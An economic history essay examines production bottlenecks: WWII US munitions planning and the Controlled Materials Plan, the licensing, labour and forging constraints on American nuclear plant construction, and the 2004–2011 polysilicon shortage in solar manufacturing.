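They began with national income, which an analysis Nathan presented in February 1942 put at $105–110 billion for 1942 and about $125 billion for 1943. Of this, the country could devote $40 billion to munitions and war construction in 1942 and $60 billion in 1943, in addition to soldiers' pay and food. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein 2001) describes this as an early use of national accounts, then a new technique. The accounts set a limit because workers and materials used for weapons could not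 also meet civilians' basic needs.

Kuznets also compared the programme's requirements with the supply of particular inputs in a March 1942 study, which is summarised in a Hoover Institution review of Jim Lacey's book *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*. He expected definite shortages of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder in 1942. For 1943 he added copper and zinc, and also steel and aluminium if essential civilian uses were counted. Some types of machine tool would take more than two years to supply in the numbers required for 1942. The programme also needed more workers than the country could provide.

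The table gives the main results for munitions and war construction, in billions of dollars.

| Date of estimate | Goal for 1942 | Feasible in 1942 | Goal for 1943 | Feasible in 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 62.6 | 40 | 110.1 | 60 |
| September 1942 | 55 | 45–47 | 97 | 75–80 |

In March the goals exceeded the feasible level by 56% for 1942 and by more than 80% for 1943. The September goal for 1943 includes work left over from 1942, and without that work the gap shrinks to about $10 billion. *Full Tide of War* gives a larger goal for 1943, $115 billion, perhaps because that figure includes pay and other spending. The March estimates of what was feasible are in 1941 prices, so some of the apparent improvement by September may be due to inflation.

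May and Nathan warned in March that trying to meet the goals would leave the country with new plants without materials and large quantities of half-finished goods. The reason is that each product needs its parts in fixed proportions. If ten tanks' worth of engines is spread over fifteen tanks, the factory may finish fewer than ten. By the autumn the Planning Committee had evidence of such imbalance. Output of items that were easy to make was well above schedule, while output of the harder items that had to go with them was well below it.

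In the September report, Kuznets based his conclusion mainly on how fast production had been rising and how fast it could reasonably be expected to rise. He did not identify any one resource as the bottleneck, and wrote that a shortage or surplus of one resource did not by itself determine whether a programme was feasible.

General Brehon Somervell, the army's chief supply officer, rejected the report and wrote that it should "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". He called its data unreliable and said the differences between Kuznets's estimates were too small to justify changing all the goals. He preferred to trust the president, board chairman Donald Nelson and soldiers who knew something about production.

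Somervell was partly right about the margin of error. *Full Tide of War* reports that the country produced about 10% more in 1942 than the $40 billion the economists had thought possible. The $10 billion gap for 1943 was not much larger in percentage terms. But the unfinished work of 1942 would carry over into 1943, and including it made the 1943 goal about a quarter too high. Actual output in 1942, roughly $44 billion, was also close to Kuznets's September forecast and far below the original goal.

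The two sides also disagreed about what production goals were for. The board accepted that an ambitious goal might push manufacturers to do more than they thought they could, but argued that an impossible one threw production out of balance and made it harder to control where materials went. According to HistoryNet, the dispute lasted two weeks and ended in a compromise. The military accepted that its goals should not be far above the estimated maximum, and Nelson agreed to a new system for rationing materials.

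Some of the cuts had come before the compromise. The army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $45 billion in April to $38 billion in May, rose to $40 billion in September and fell to $31 billion on 12 November. The last cut came with less than two months of the year left, so it could have done little more than match the target to what the army was going to receive. The aircraft schedule for 1943 reached 109,000 planes before falling to 86,000. Edelstein concludes that Kuznets and Nathan had an immediate effect on war spending in both years. The Hoover Institution review also credits their work with showing that the invasion of Europe would have to wait until at least 1944, though that date did not depend on production alone.

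### Ships without the right plate

The shortages also affected merchant shipbuilding. President Roosevelt wanted ships with a total carrying capacity of 8 million tons built in 1942. The yards completed 1.17 million tons in the first four months, so they would have to build almost three times as fast for the rest of the year to meet his target. According to TIME's *U.S. At War*, Roosevelt said production was generally going well except for ships, and he blamed a lack of steel plates.

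In May 1942 Mordecai Ezekiel, a consultant to the Planning Committee, investigated the shipbuilding delays. The yards were due to receive 900,000 tons of plate in the second quarter, and he thought they needed 1.2 million. But by October 1941 the yards had already received enough steel, measured by weight, for 55 more ships than they had finished by April 1942. Much of it was in the wrong sizes or had arrived in the wrong order, and a yard can't use deck plates while it is still waiting for the bottom plates of a hull.

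Apart from the shortage of steel, the country was short of plate. This was partly a result of prices and scheduling, and the board could relieve it without building new steelworks. Mills that rolled thin strip could switch to plate at fairly little cost, and Ezekiel listed four that could together add 95,000 tons a month. Strip was more profitable, so he suggested paying more for plate or pooling the mills' profits.

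Parts were harder to obtain. About 30 of the 183 faster ships planned for 1942 would slip into 1943 because of shortages of turbines and gears. The plants that were to make these parts had been under construction since the early summer of 1941, but the last of their machine tools had not arrived. The simpler steam engines used in slower emergency cargo ships were ahead of schedule, with enough to spare for another 75 vessels. Ezekiel attributed the limit on the slower ships to the shipyards, where inexperienced managers and workers were slow to cut and assemble the steel.

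On 4 July Roosevelt authorised Nelson to cut back the shipbuilding programme. The board also stopped several expansion projects, including the Higgins shipyard, which would have needed plate that existing yards could use sooner. The cutback probably affected planned additions more than the original target. *Full Tide of War* records that the merchant programme rose to 9 million tons at one stage but otherwise stayed at about 8 million throughout 1942.

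Ezekiel had expected the yards to finish only 6 to 6.5 million tons if the shortages continued. The shortfall of 1.5 to 2 million tons equaled about two months of work at the pace the yards needed to reach. He also thought they could build at least 15 million tons in 1943, so even his pessimistic forecast implied a delay rather than a lasting limit on output.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

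Nelson accepted the Controlled Materials Plan, a rationing system that Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had become a vice chairman of the board, announced on 2 November 1942. The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so an agency that received less metal would have to make fewer weapons and would then need fewer workers and parts.

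The plan worked in five steps:

1. Each "claimant agency" told the board how much of each metal it needed. There were seven at first, including the War Department, the navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships.
2. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency adjusted its programme to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
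4. Each contractor received an allotment number, which served as a ration ticket for a particular programme and month. It passed the number on to its subcontractors with their share of the metal.
5. The mills filled orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the board.

Misuse could bring a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Makers of widely used products, who sold small quantities to many customers, applied directly to the board.

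Unlike a priority rating, an allotment under the plan specified a quantity and a date. The plan also left more decisions to the agencies and contractors than the Production Requirements Plan had. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore see it as a retreat from detailed central planning, although historians have often described it as the opposite.

The figures for the fourth quarter of 1943 show the plan in operation. Steel is in millions of short tons and the other metals are in millions of pounds.

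| Metal | Requested by agencies | Expected supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27% more carbon steel than the mills were expected to make, partly because they knew that the board would cut their requests. Yet they did not pass on everything they received, because they had overstated their needs, reduced their programmes after receiving the metal, found it elsewhere or kept some in reserve. Only the last reason suggests that metal was scarce.

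Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that supply and demand were close to balance by the time the plan took effect. The evidence for this is strong for aluminium, since contractors received tickets for only 88% of the supply, and fairly strong for copper, at 96%. It is weaker for carbon steel, where tickets exceeded supply by 3%. More tickets probably went unused further down the supply chain, but the board left no figures on this.

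The plan did not directly control parts such as valves, motors and pumps, which by the winter of 1942–43 were often scarcer than metal. TIME's *Business* reports that shortages of parts held up escort vessels, aviation fuel plants and synthetic rubber plants, and that the head of the rubber programme got only 43.6% of what he wanted. From February 1943, the board dealt with parts through separate orders that let it approve manufacturers' delivery schedules and move work from overloaded plants to others.

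### Did the plan raise output?

For decades most historians credited the Controlled Materials Plan with breaking the bottlenecks. The journalist Eliot Janeway argued in 1951 that the plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He noted that the United States produced a little over $30 billion of munitions in 1942, before the plan, and almost $60 billion in 1943, when it was in force.

Annual totals don't show the order of events. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory only in July. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used the War Production Board's monthly index of munitions output, which weights the quantities of different weapons by fixed prices. That index was already at 86% of its wartime peak in July 1943. By Kuznets's separate quarterly estimates, war output rose only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

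Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested for breaks in trend. For most types of weapon, they looked for dates when the average monthly change in the index shifted by more than chance would explain. They first searched for one break at a time in overlapping periods, then used a method that allows for several breaks. Both methods found the same two dates for total munitions.

| Period | Average monthly change in total munitions index |
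|---|---|
| July 1940 to January 1942 | +0.65 points |
| January 1942 to December 1943 | +4.35 points |
| After December 1943 | −0.77 points |

Production growth accelerated just after Pearl Harbor, not when the plan started, and ended when the government began to cut orders. Ammunition was the only category in which growth accelerated between those dates, in February 1943, two months before the trial period. Growth in gun production slowed in January 1943.

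Manufacturers might have changed their behaviour as soon as they heard about the plan in November 1942. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this, because the board had little credibility by then. *Business Week* put "final" in quotation marks when it reported on the final plan. News of rationing could also have encouraged firms to hoard metal before rationing began.

The plan could still have made production more efficient without making it grow faster. In the Maritime Commission's yards, output per hour of labour rose by about 12% between July 1943 and its first peak, so the plan contributed at most that much there. Most of the gain probably came from building the same ship many times. In aircraft production, the office that distributed certain aluminium parts overstated its needs for the first two quarters of the plan, so its allotment did not limit what it could get. By the time the board corrected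 the figures, aluminium output had passed its peak.

These results rule out the plan as the cause of the large rise in output between early 1942 and the middle of 1943. They are weaker evidence of its effect afterwards. Landon-Lane and Rockoff estimated that the plan raised monthly growth by 1.16 percentage points, after allowing for the number of unemployed workers. The reported t-statistic of 0.41 implies a 95% range from a loss of about 4.4 points to a gain of about 6.7. Most categories peaked within months of the plan's start, which left too little data to tell whether the plan was useless or very helpful.

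An index of total output can't show whether the right weapons were being made, either. If the plan moved steel from trucks to landing craft, it could have mattered a great deal to the war without changing the total. The plan may also have prevented a fall in output. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this unlikely, because a factory with its workers, suppliers and methods in place can normally keep going. But a monthly index can't show what would have happened without rationing.

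### Time to build as a rival explanation

Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that output was slow to rise at first mostly because new capacity took time to build. High prices and government finance led firms to expand, much as the California gold rush had drawn miners. But firms still needed time to put up factories, train workers and solve technical problems, whatever system Washington used to distribute metal.

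*Defensive War* reports that new factory projects fell sharply after the middle of 1942 and that construction and tooling began to decline about six months later. By then the country had built most of its aircraft, ammunition, aluminium and shipbuilding plants. Munitions output per worker nearly tripled between September 1941 and September 1942, before the Controlled Materials Plan was announced. New aircraft factories had hired workers before there was much work for them, so output per worker was bound to rise as production started.

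But the shortages were real. In the summer of 1942 scores of production lines closed for short periods because firms were competing for the same parts. The turbine and gear plants took longer to start because their machine tools were late. Shortages can lengthen the time to build, and the monthly index does not separate these delays from the time that construction would have taken anyway. The index would look much the same whether plants needed 18 months to build, or needed 12 months and then waited six for parts.

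The excessive programme probably also made the wait longer. Buyers ordered factories that would have no workers or materials, and building them took steel and machinery that other plants could have used sooner. Cutting the programme may therefore have helped more than rationing did. This is hard to confirm from the index, because total output grew at a steady rate before and after the cuts of autumn 1942. The cuts may still have kept growth from slowing.

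The metal shortages ended mainly because supply caught up with a smaller programme. Alcoa, the main American aluminium producer, tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 after the government offered it low-risk contracts. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944. Each then fell because orders fell, while mills still had spare capacity. By 1944, shortages of propulsion machinery and of skilled workers and managers limited shipbuilding more than the supply of steel did.

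### Silver in place of copper

The Manhattan Project got around the copper shortage by borrowing silver from the Treasury. One of its methods for separating uranium, used at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, required electromagnets with thousands of tons of metal in their coils and connecting bars. Copper was the normal choice, but silver conducts electricity slightly better, and the Treasury had a large stock of it. From 1942 the Treasury lent the project about 14,700 short tons, almost all of which was eventually returned.

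Silver is denser than copper, so the same magnets would have needed roughly 13,000 tons of copper. That is 7–8% of the unalloyed copper that the War Production Board expected for the last quarter of 1943, or just over 1% if copper alloys are included. The substitution greatly helped the Manhattan Project but did little to reduce the national shortage.

The substitution worked because silver does almost the same job as copper in a magnet and because the Treasury's silver was sitting idle. Silver would normally have been far too expensive, but the Treasury was lending it and expected to get it back. A maker of brass cartridge cases could not have done the same, because it used up its copper and had no government stock to borrow from.

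## Permits, labour and heavy forgings in nuclear power, 1965–2011

American electric utilities that ordered nuclear reactors from the mid-1960s needed the same things manufacturers had waited for in 1942, which were metal, parts and machines, but they also needed two federal licences for each reactor. By 1970 some utility executives were complaining that licensing was holding the industry back, and licensing is still a common explanation for the expansion's failure. By about 1983 utilities had cancelled roughly 45% of the reactor capacity they had ever ordered, and more cancellations were expected. After 1978 they placed no new orders for decades.

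### Orders and construction times

In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, explains that the company expected to lose money on the contract but hoped it would attract other buyers. It did, and utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968. Manufacturers also began selling much larger reactors. By the late 1960s they offered designs of around 1,000 megawatts, although their operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less.

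The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) compares utilities' expectations at the start of construction with the actual outcomes for 75 reactors. The costs below are overnight costs, or what a plant would cost if it were built in one night with no interest to pay, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

| Construction began | Reactors | Expected months | Actual months | Expected cost | Actual cost |
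|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 52 | 91 | 298 | 623 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 55 | 107 | 361 | 1,062 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 59 | 132 | 404 | 1,407 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 65 | 131 | 594 | 1,891 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 68 | 132 | 615 | 2,346 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 74 | 112 | 794 | 2,132 |

Construction times rose from seven and a half years to eleven and then levelled off. The improvement in the last row may not be real, because the sample includes only reactors due to open by the end of 1986, which leaves out the slowest of the later ones. Eight reactors in the last two groups were also still unfinished.

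### The two licences and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

A utility first sent a safety analysis to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. AEC staff and a panel of outside experts reviewed the analysis. If they found "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, the AEC issued a construction permit, even though the design was not final. Once the utility had built the plant, the AEC checked it again before issuing an operating licence. This two-step process let construction begin early, but it also let the regulator require changes to a half-built plant.

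The surge in orders overwhelmed the reviewers. According to Walker, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600%. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. That increase is small compared with the 41 months by which construction times rose between the 1966–67 and 1970–71 groups.

A bigger interruption followed from a law that took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely mostly on other agencies' assessments, but in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that this was not enough. The AEC then had to carry out its own environmental reviews, including for many plants it had already dealt with. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost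 5* (Davis, 2019) quotes the AEC's account that 97 reactors were waiting for permits or licences at the start of 1972, and that it had issued no construction permit or full-power operating licence for about a year.

The halt lasted 17 months and ended in May 1972, so it began in about December 1970, half a year before the court ruled. The ruling can therefore only have prolonged the halt, although Davis names it as the cause. Safety doubts may have contributed. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped from a small model reactor without reaching the core.

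Licensing had stalled, but most plants were only delayed. Engineers first expected the new reviews to add two years to each project, but by 1973 the average for a construction permit was under ten months. Meanwhile, most reactors already under construction could go ahead. Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, written soon after the ruling, mentions only partial suspensions in a few cases.

### Rules that changed during construction

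Regulators kept adding safety rules after the halt, especially after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, the operators misread the signs and about half of the reactor core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, stopped granting operating licences. It resumed allowing fuel loading and low-power tests in February 1980 and issued the next full-power licence in August. It also tightened its rules on operator training and small equipment failures, and required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of a plant.

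The evacuation rule stopped at least one finished plant. New York State refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed not to run it.

Most new rules increased the labour and material a plant needed rather than forbidding it. By the minimum rule, the same supply of workers or cable then supports fewer reactors. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that a typical plant of 1971 needed about 2,000 feet of cable per megawatt, and that plants due to open in 1982–85 needed about 5,000. Labour by manual tradespeople rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1967 to 21.6 hours for plants due in 1982–85. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that is a rise from about 1,750 worker-years to 10,800.

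The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the extra labour to stricter rules, quality checks and how managers responded to both. These causes are hard to separate because changing a rule halfway through a project also makes the project harder to manage.

### Were workers scarce, or were their hours wasted?

The Atomic Energy Commission in 1973 and the General Accounting Office's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) both listed a shortage of skilled workers among the industry's problems. A sixfold increase in labour per kilowatt could cause such a shortage even if the number of welders and pipefitters did not fall.

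*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of where the money went. The researchers first tested whether reactors became cheaper with repetition. Across 107 American plants, overnight cost more than doubled each time total installed capacity doubled. Newer, more expensive designs replacing older ones could explain this, so they also examined separately the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed. Costs rose within all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

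They then divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 accounts, using government estimates for 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase between those years. The reactor itself was nominally the same throughout.

A more detailed model of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, calculates cost from the volume of each material, its price, wages and the amount of material workers install per hour. Between 1976 and 1987 the amount installed per hour fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete, and this caused most of the rise in the building's cost. The study attributes roughly 30% of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and checks interfering with work on site. Another 30% or so came from research and design changes, some of which also served safety, so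 the first figure is better read as a minimum for the effect of safety rules. The split depends on judgement about what caused each change, and the direct cost of the containment building is only 3–4% of the cost of a plant.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also cite interviews indicating that manual workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for materials or tools, or because crews got in one another's way. By the test of idle inputs, labour was not the bottleneck on such a site, since extra workers would have had to wait too. Good managers may have been scarcer than workers, as in the British shell factories of 1916. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, and that their costs fell with experience, while outside contractors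 showed no such improvement.

### Costs in other countries

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, and that costs depend on each country's institutions, rules and industry. It used overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Earlier studies had concentrated on the United States and France and covered about a quarter of the reactors built worldwide. The wider coverage helps test whether American licensing was the main reason nuclear construction became more expensive, since it couldn't be if costs rose everywhere.

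Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which grows as construction slows. They also argued that early demonstration reactors are a poor guide to modern ones, and that the French figures omit €10 billion of engineering and other costs. In their reading, only South Korea's costs fell in the modern era, and the national utility supplied those figures without an independent audit. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had, among other errors, confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs.

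The critics are right that the Korean data are weak evidence on their own. But AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* also shows American overnight costs reaching nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while French costs rose less. Adding the missing €10 billion would raise the French total by about 14%, too little to close the gap. Some of the American increase was therefore probably avoidable, though the comparison does not show how much of the increase came from licensing.

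The two sides also disagreed about Three Mile Island. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports from the Lovering data that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. This comparison overstates the effect of the accident, because slow projects were more likely to be unfinished in 1979. Grouping reactors by the year construction began avoids this bias. Overnight costs were 70% higher for reactors begun in 1968–69 than for those begun in 1966–67, and the later group opened on average in 1977 or 1978, before the accident. Koomey and colleagues add that 40% of American cancellations came before it.

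### Interest rates and electricity demand

High interest rates explain only a minor part of the rise in reactor costs. With interest included, a reactor begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, and one begun in 1974–75 cost about $3,100. The Energy Information Administration attributes three-quarters of the difference to the use of more labour, materials, equipment and land, and the rest to interest, longer construction and rising input prices. The real interest rate on reactor loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, and was high only after 1981, when orders had already stopped.

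Utilities had to borrow in nominal dollars, and inflation made those sums very large. Their annual spending on new plants rose from about $10 billion in 1970 to more than $28 billion in 1982, and they had to raise over two-thirds of it from outside investors. In 1981 their shares sold on average for 70% of book value. Finance therefore explains the cancelled plants better than it explains slow construction.

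Weaker demand is the explanation that best fits the end of reactor orders. Electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. A utility that in 1972 expected the old rate to continue would have planned for demand to double in ten years, but growth at the new rate would have raised demand by only 29%. Utilities placed just 13 reactor orders after 1975 and later cancelled or indefinitely deferred all of them. The licensing halt of 1971–72 had not deterred buyers. At the end of 1973, 199 American reactors were operating, under construction or on order.

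The average reserve margin, which is spare generating capacity as a share of peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982. If permits had capped the supply of electricity, power should have become scarce instead.

Slower demand growth does not fully explain the cancellations, because it affected coal plants too. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors between 1972 and 1983, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled. Coal plants still took about five years to build, and their cost had roughly tripled, while that of reactors had risen more than fivefold. The owner of a reactor that took eleven years to complete also had to forecast demand eleven years ahead. Changing rules and poor site management made reactors slow to build and expensive, and the fall in demand growth then gave utilities a reason to stop ordering them. Nobody can say whether licensing would have limited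 the industry's growth if demand had kept growing at 7% a year.

### How a permit differs from a physical input

A government can end a shortage of permits with a policy decision, without waiting for new factories, as the AEC did when it resumed licensing in May 1972. The AEC also found ways to reduce the review time per reactor. From 1973 a manufacturer could submit a standard design once, and utilities that bought it then needed a detailed review only of the site and the rest of the plant. Several identical plants could also share a single review. In November 1973 President Nixon asked the AEC to help cut the total time for a new plant from about ten years to six, but utilities almost stopped ordering reactors before these changes could have much effect.

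A buyer can't get more permits by offering a higher price. A utility short of steel can outbid other buyers, and the higher price encourages mills to produce more. Permits have no price, so only the queue shows that they are scarce. Money can still help to meet a permit's conditions, as when utilities largely ended a long dispute over warm waste water by paying for cooling towers, and a regulator with a larger budget can hire more reviewers. But no payment could have made New York State join the evacuation planning for Shoreham. The permits that data centres need today also depend on decisions that developers cannot simply buy.

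### The forging shortage that was forecast for the 2000s

In the mid-2000s utilities in many countries again planned large numbers of reactors, and this time the expected bottleneck was heavy steel forgings. The largest new reactors needed forgings made from single ingots of 500 to 600 tons. Making the central part of the reactor vessel in one piece lowers the risk of a leak. One factory, the Japan Steel Works plant in Muroran, Hokkaido, supplied nearly all reactor makers outside Russia. Its workers poured 600 tons of molten steel into one ingot, then heated and pressed it five times over three weeks.

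The Japan Times' *Maker of largest ingots has market lock* (2008) reported that the plant could make four of these vessel forgings a year. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, expected up to 237 new reactors by 2030, or almost eleven a year. Utilities were paying $100 million deposits for parts they would not need for years. Masahisa Nagata, the head of Japan Steel Works, said any competitor would need more than five years to catch up.

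Nagata had an interest in saying so, and buyers had alternatives. Doosan in South Korea, China First Heavy Industries and Japan Casting & Forging were trying to enter the market. The French reactor builder Areva was considering changing its design to use a 350-ton ingot, which it could make itself after investing about $155 million. Manufacturers could also weld two smaller forgings together, as American and French firms had done for decades.

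Japan Steel Works was also expanding, but cautiously. It had lost money for three straight years after Germany decided in 1998 to phase out nuclear power, and one of its managers questioned how many American plants utilities would really build. American toolmakers had similarly feared a glut in 1940. World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works to triple capacity* reported that the company would raise its capacity from four sets of vessel forgings a year to twelve by mid-2012. The first phase, which included a second 14,000-tonne press, cost ¥50 billion, or about $530 million according to World Nuclear News' *Links for the supply chain*. An executive at the construction firm Fluor put the price of heavy forgings at $300–350 million per reactor, so the first phase cost less than the forgings for two reactors.

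Twelve sets a year would have covered the forecast average of almost eleven reactors, even without the rival suppliers. If the orders had come, the shortage would probably have delayed the first few years of the expansion and then eased, though a rush of orders could have prolonged it.

The orders for forgings did not come. In February 2008 the Texas power producer NRG paused its application for two reactors, although it had reserved the forgings. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, World Nuclear News' *JSW optimistic over order book* reported that Japan Steel Works expected six or seven large overseas orders a year. If each order had been a full set of forgings for one reactor, they would have used just over half of the planned capacity. If a set took several orders, they would have used even less.

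The length of the 2008 queue had also overstated demand. UniStar, a joint venture of the American company Constellation Energy and the French utility EDF, reserved forgings in 2006 for a reactor it hoped to finish in 2015. Utility Dive reports that the NRC later refused to license one of UniStar's planned reactors, a third unit at Calvert Cliffs, because EDF had become the company's sole owner and American law does not allow a foreign company to own a reactor outright.

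## Purified silicon in the solar boom, 2004–2011

The forging shortage of the 2000s never came because utilities did not order the reactors. Orders for solar panels, by contrast, grew faster than almost anyone had predicted, and manufacturers ran short of polysilicon, the highly purified silicon used in more than 90% of solar cells. The spot price, which firms pay when they buy without a long-term contract, rose from about $28 per kilogram in 2003 to about $475 in March 2008, then fell to about $16 by December 2012.

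### Living on chipmakers' leftovers

Quartz contains plenty of silicon, but solar cells and computer chips need silicon that is almost free of other elements. In the standard method, the Siemens process, a plant combines metallurgical silicon with hydrogen chloride to make a liquid called trichlorosilane. It purifies the liquid by distillation, then passes the vapour over thin silicon rods heated to more than 1,000°C. Pure silicon, known as polysilicon, builds up on the rods. Other firms melt the polysilicon into ingots, saw the ingots into wafers and make the wafers into cells.

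Until 1998 the solar industry was small enough to meet its needs with scrap and substandard silicon from the chip industry. A slump in chip sales that year left polysilicon makers with new plants and too few customers, so they used the spare capacity to make a slightly less pure grade for solar cells. The trade magazine Sun & Wind Energy (2005) estimated that solar firms used 2,300 tonnes of silicon in 1998, nearly all of it scrap. By its estimate, they used 10,600 tonnes in 2004, about three-quarters of it made for them.

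This spare capacity was bound to run out, and a 1999 study for the European Commission predicted a silicon crisis towards 2005. But polysilicon makers had suffered from their last expansion and wanted firm commitments before they built again. Solar firms saw no reason to commit while spot silicon was cheap. In July 2003 the German producer Wacker announced that it would raise its solar-grade capacity to 2,600 tonnes, but customers did not take up the whole offer, and Wacker stopped at just under 2,000.

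In January 2004 Germany raised the guaranteed price for solar electricity, and its installations roughly quadrupled that year. But an established polysilicon maker needed 18 to 24 months to expand. According to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis*, a new plant could easily take three years to design, build and bring up to full output. New purification methods took even longer. The Japanese producer Tokuyama planned to open a trial plant for one such method at the end of 2005, but by 2006 it had postponed the opening to early 2007 because of unsolved technical problems.

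### Prices and supply up to the 2008 peak

| Year | Growth in solar installations | Silicon for solar cells (thousand tonnes) | Polysilicon for all uses (thousand tonnes) | Typical contract price ($/kg) | Average spot price ($/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | – | – | – | 24 | 28 |
| 2004 | 90% | 14 | 29 | 32 | 45 |
| 2005 | 35% | 16 | 32 | – | 115 |
| 2006 | 19% | 19 | 37 | 50–80 | 250 |
| 2007 | 62% | 30 | 49 | about 70 | 330 |
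| 2008 | 116% | – | at least 44 | 70–80 | 360 |

The growth rates and spot prices are from Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025). The tonnages for 2004–06 are year-end capacities from Sun & Wind Energy's *Full steam ahead* (2006), and those for 2006 were forecasts. Those for 2007 are the Prometheus Institute's estimates of actual use and output, reported in Asensio (2008). The 2008 figure, from Solar Power Management's *SEMI See Polysilicon Growth* (2009), probably leaves out some producers, since shipments rose in every quarter that year.

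Contract prices are harder to establish. Kiel University's *The Great Si Crisis in 2007* cites an average of about $70 in May 2008, and Lux Research's *Solar State of the Market Q3 2008* (2008) gives just under $80 for long-term contracts. pv magazine's *What’s next for polysilicon?* says they passed $200 by 2008, but it was written later, whereas the two lower figures date from the time.

MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008) notes that panel makers paid mostly contract prices for silicon. At 10 grams of silicon per watt, a contract price of $75 per kilogram added 75 cents to the cost of each watt. At the average spot price of 2008, the silicon alone would have cost $3.60 per watt, more than the $3.10 per watt that a finished panel cost in 2003. Few firms could have survived on spot purchases. The spot market was also thin. Only three of the main producers sold there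 regularly, according to Huang and Chan (2007), so its prices exaggerated the shortage.

### A few months' delay and a higher price

Forecasters expected the shortage to slow solar growth much more than it did. In early 2005 Peter Woditsch, the head of the German wafer maker Deutsche Solar, expected the solar market to grow by 10% that year, but it grew by 35%. *Analysis of the silicon market* (van Sark, Brandsen and colleagues, 2007) predicted that output of silicon cells would fall from 1.8 gigawatts in 2005 to 1.5 in 2006, and that about half of the world's cell-making capacity might stand idle. Instead, total cell output rose by a third to 2.2 gigawatts, according to FMLink's *Solarbuzz report* (2007). The forecast had assumed that solar firms would get only 14,500 tonnes of silicon in 2006, compared with the 19,000 in the table.

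The prediction of idle factories was more accurate. Figures from the consultancy Navigant, reproduced by the blog raisimran (2007), show cell makers using 61% of their capacity in 2005 and 62% in 2006. *PV Status Report 2008* (Jäger-Waldau, 2008) gives 58% for 2007. Unused cell capacity during a scramble for silicon suggests that silicon was the input limiting production.

But these percentages overstate how much capacity was idle. If capacity grows steadily by 50% during a year and every machine runs from the day it arrives, the year's output is only 83% of year-end capacity. Jäger-Waldau adds that companies often counted production lines before they were fully working, and that some quoted capacity as the output of a factory running every hour of the year.

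The silicon shortage delayed solar installations by several months, according to a rough calculation. Cell production grew by an average of 45% a year from 1999 to 2005. If installations had kept growing at that rate after 2005, they would have been about six months ahead of actual installations in 2006 and less than three months ahead in 2007. Actual installations exceeded this trend in 2008. Even if installations could have grown by 60% a year, the delay would have been seven or eight months in 2006 and 2007 and disappeared in 2008. However, a subsidy deadline in Spain inflated the 2008 figure, so part of the recovery had little to do with silicon.

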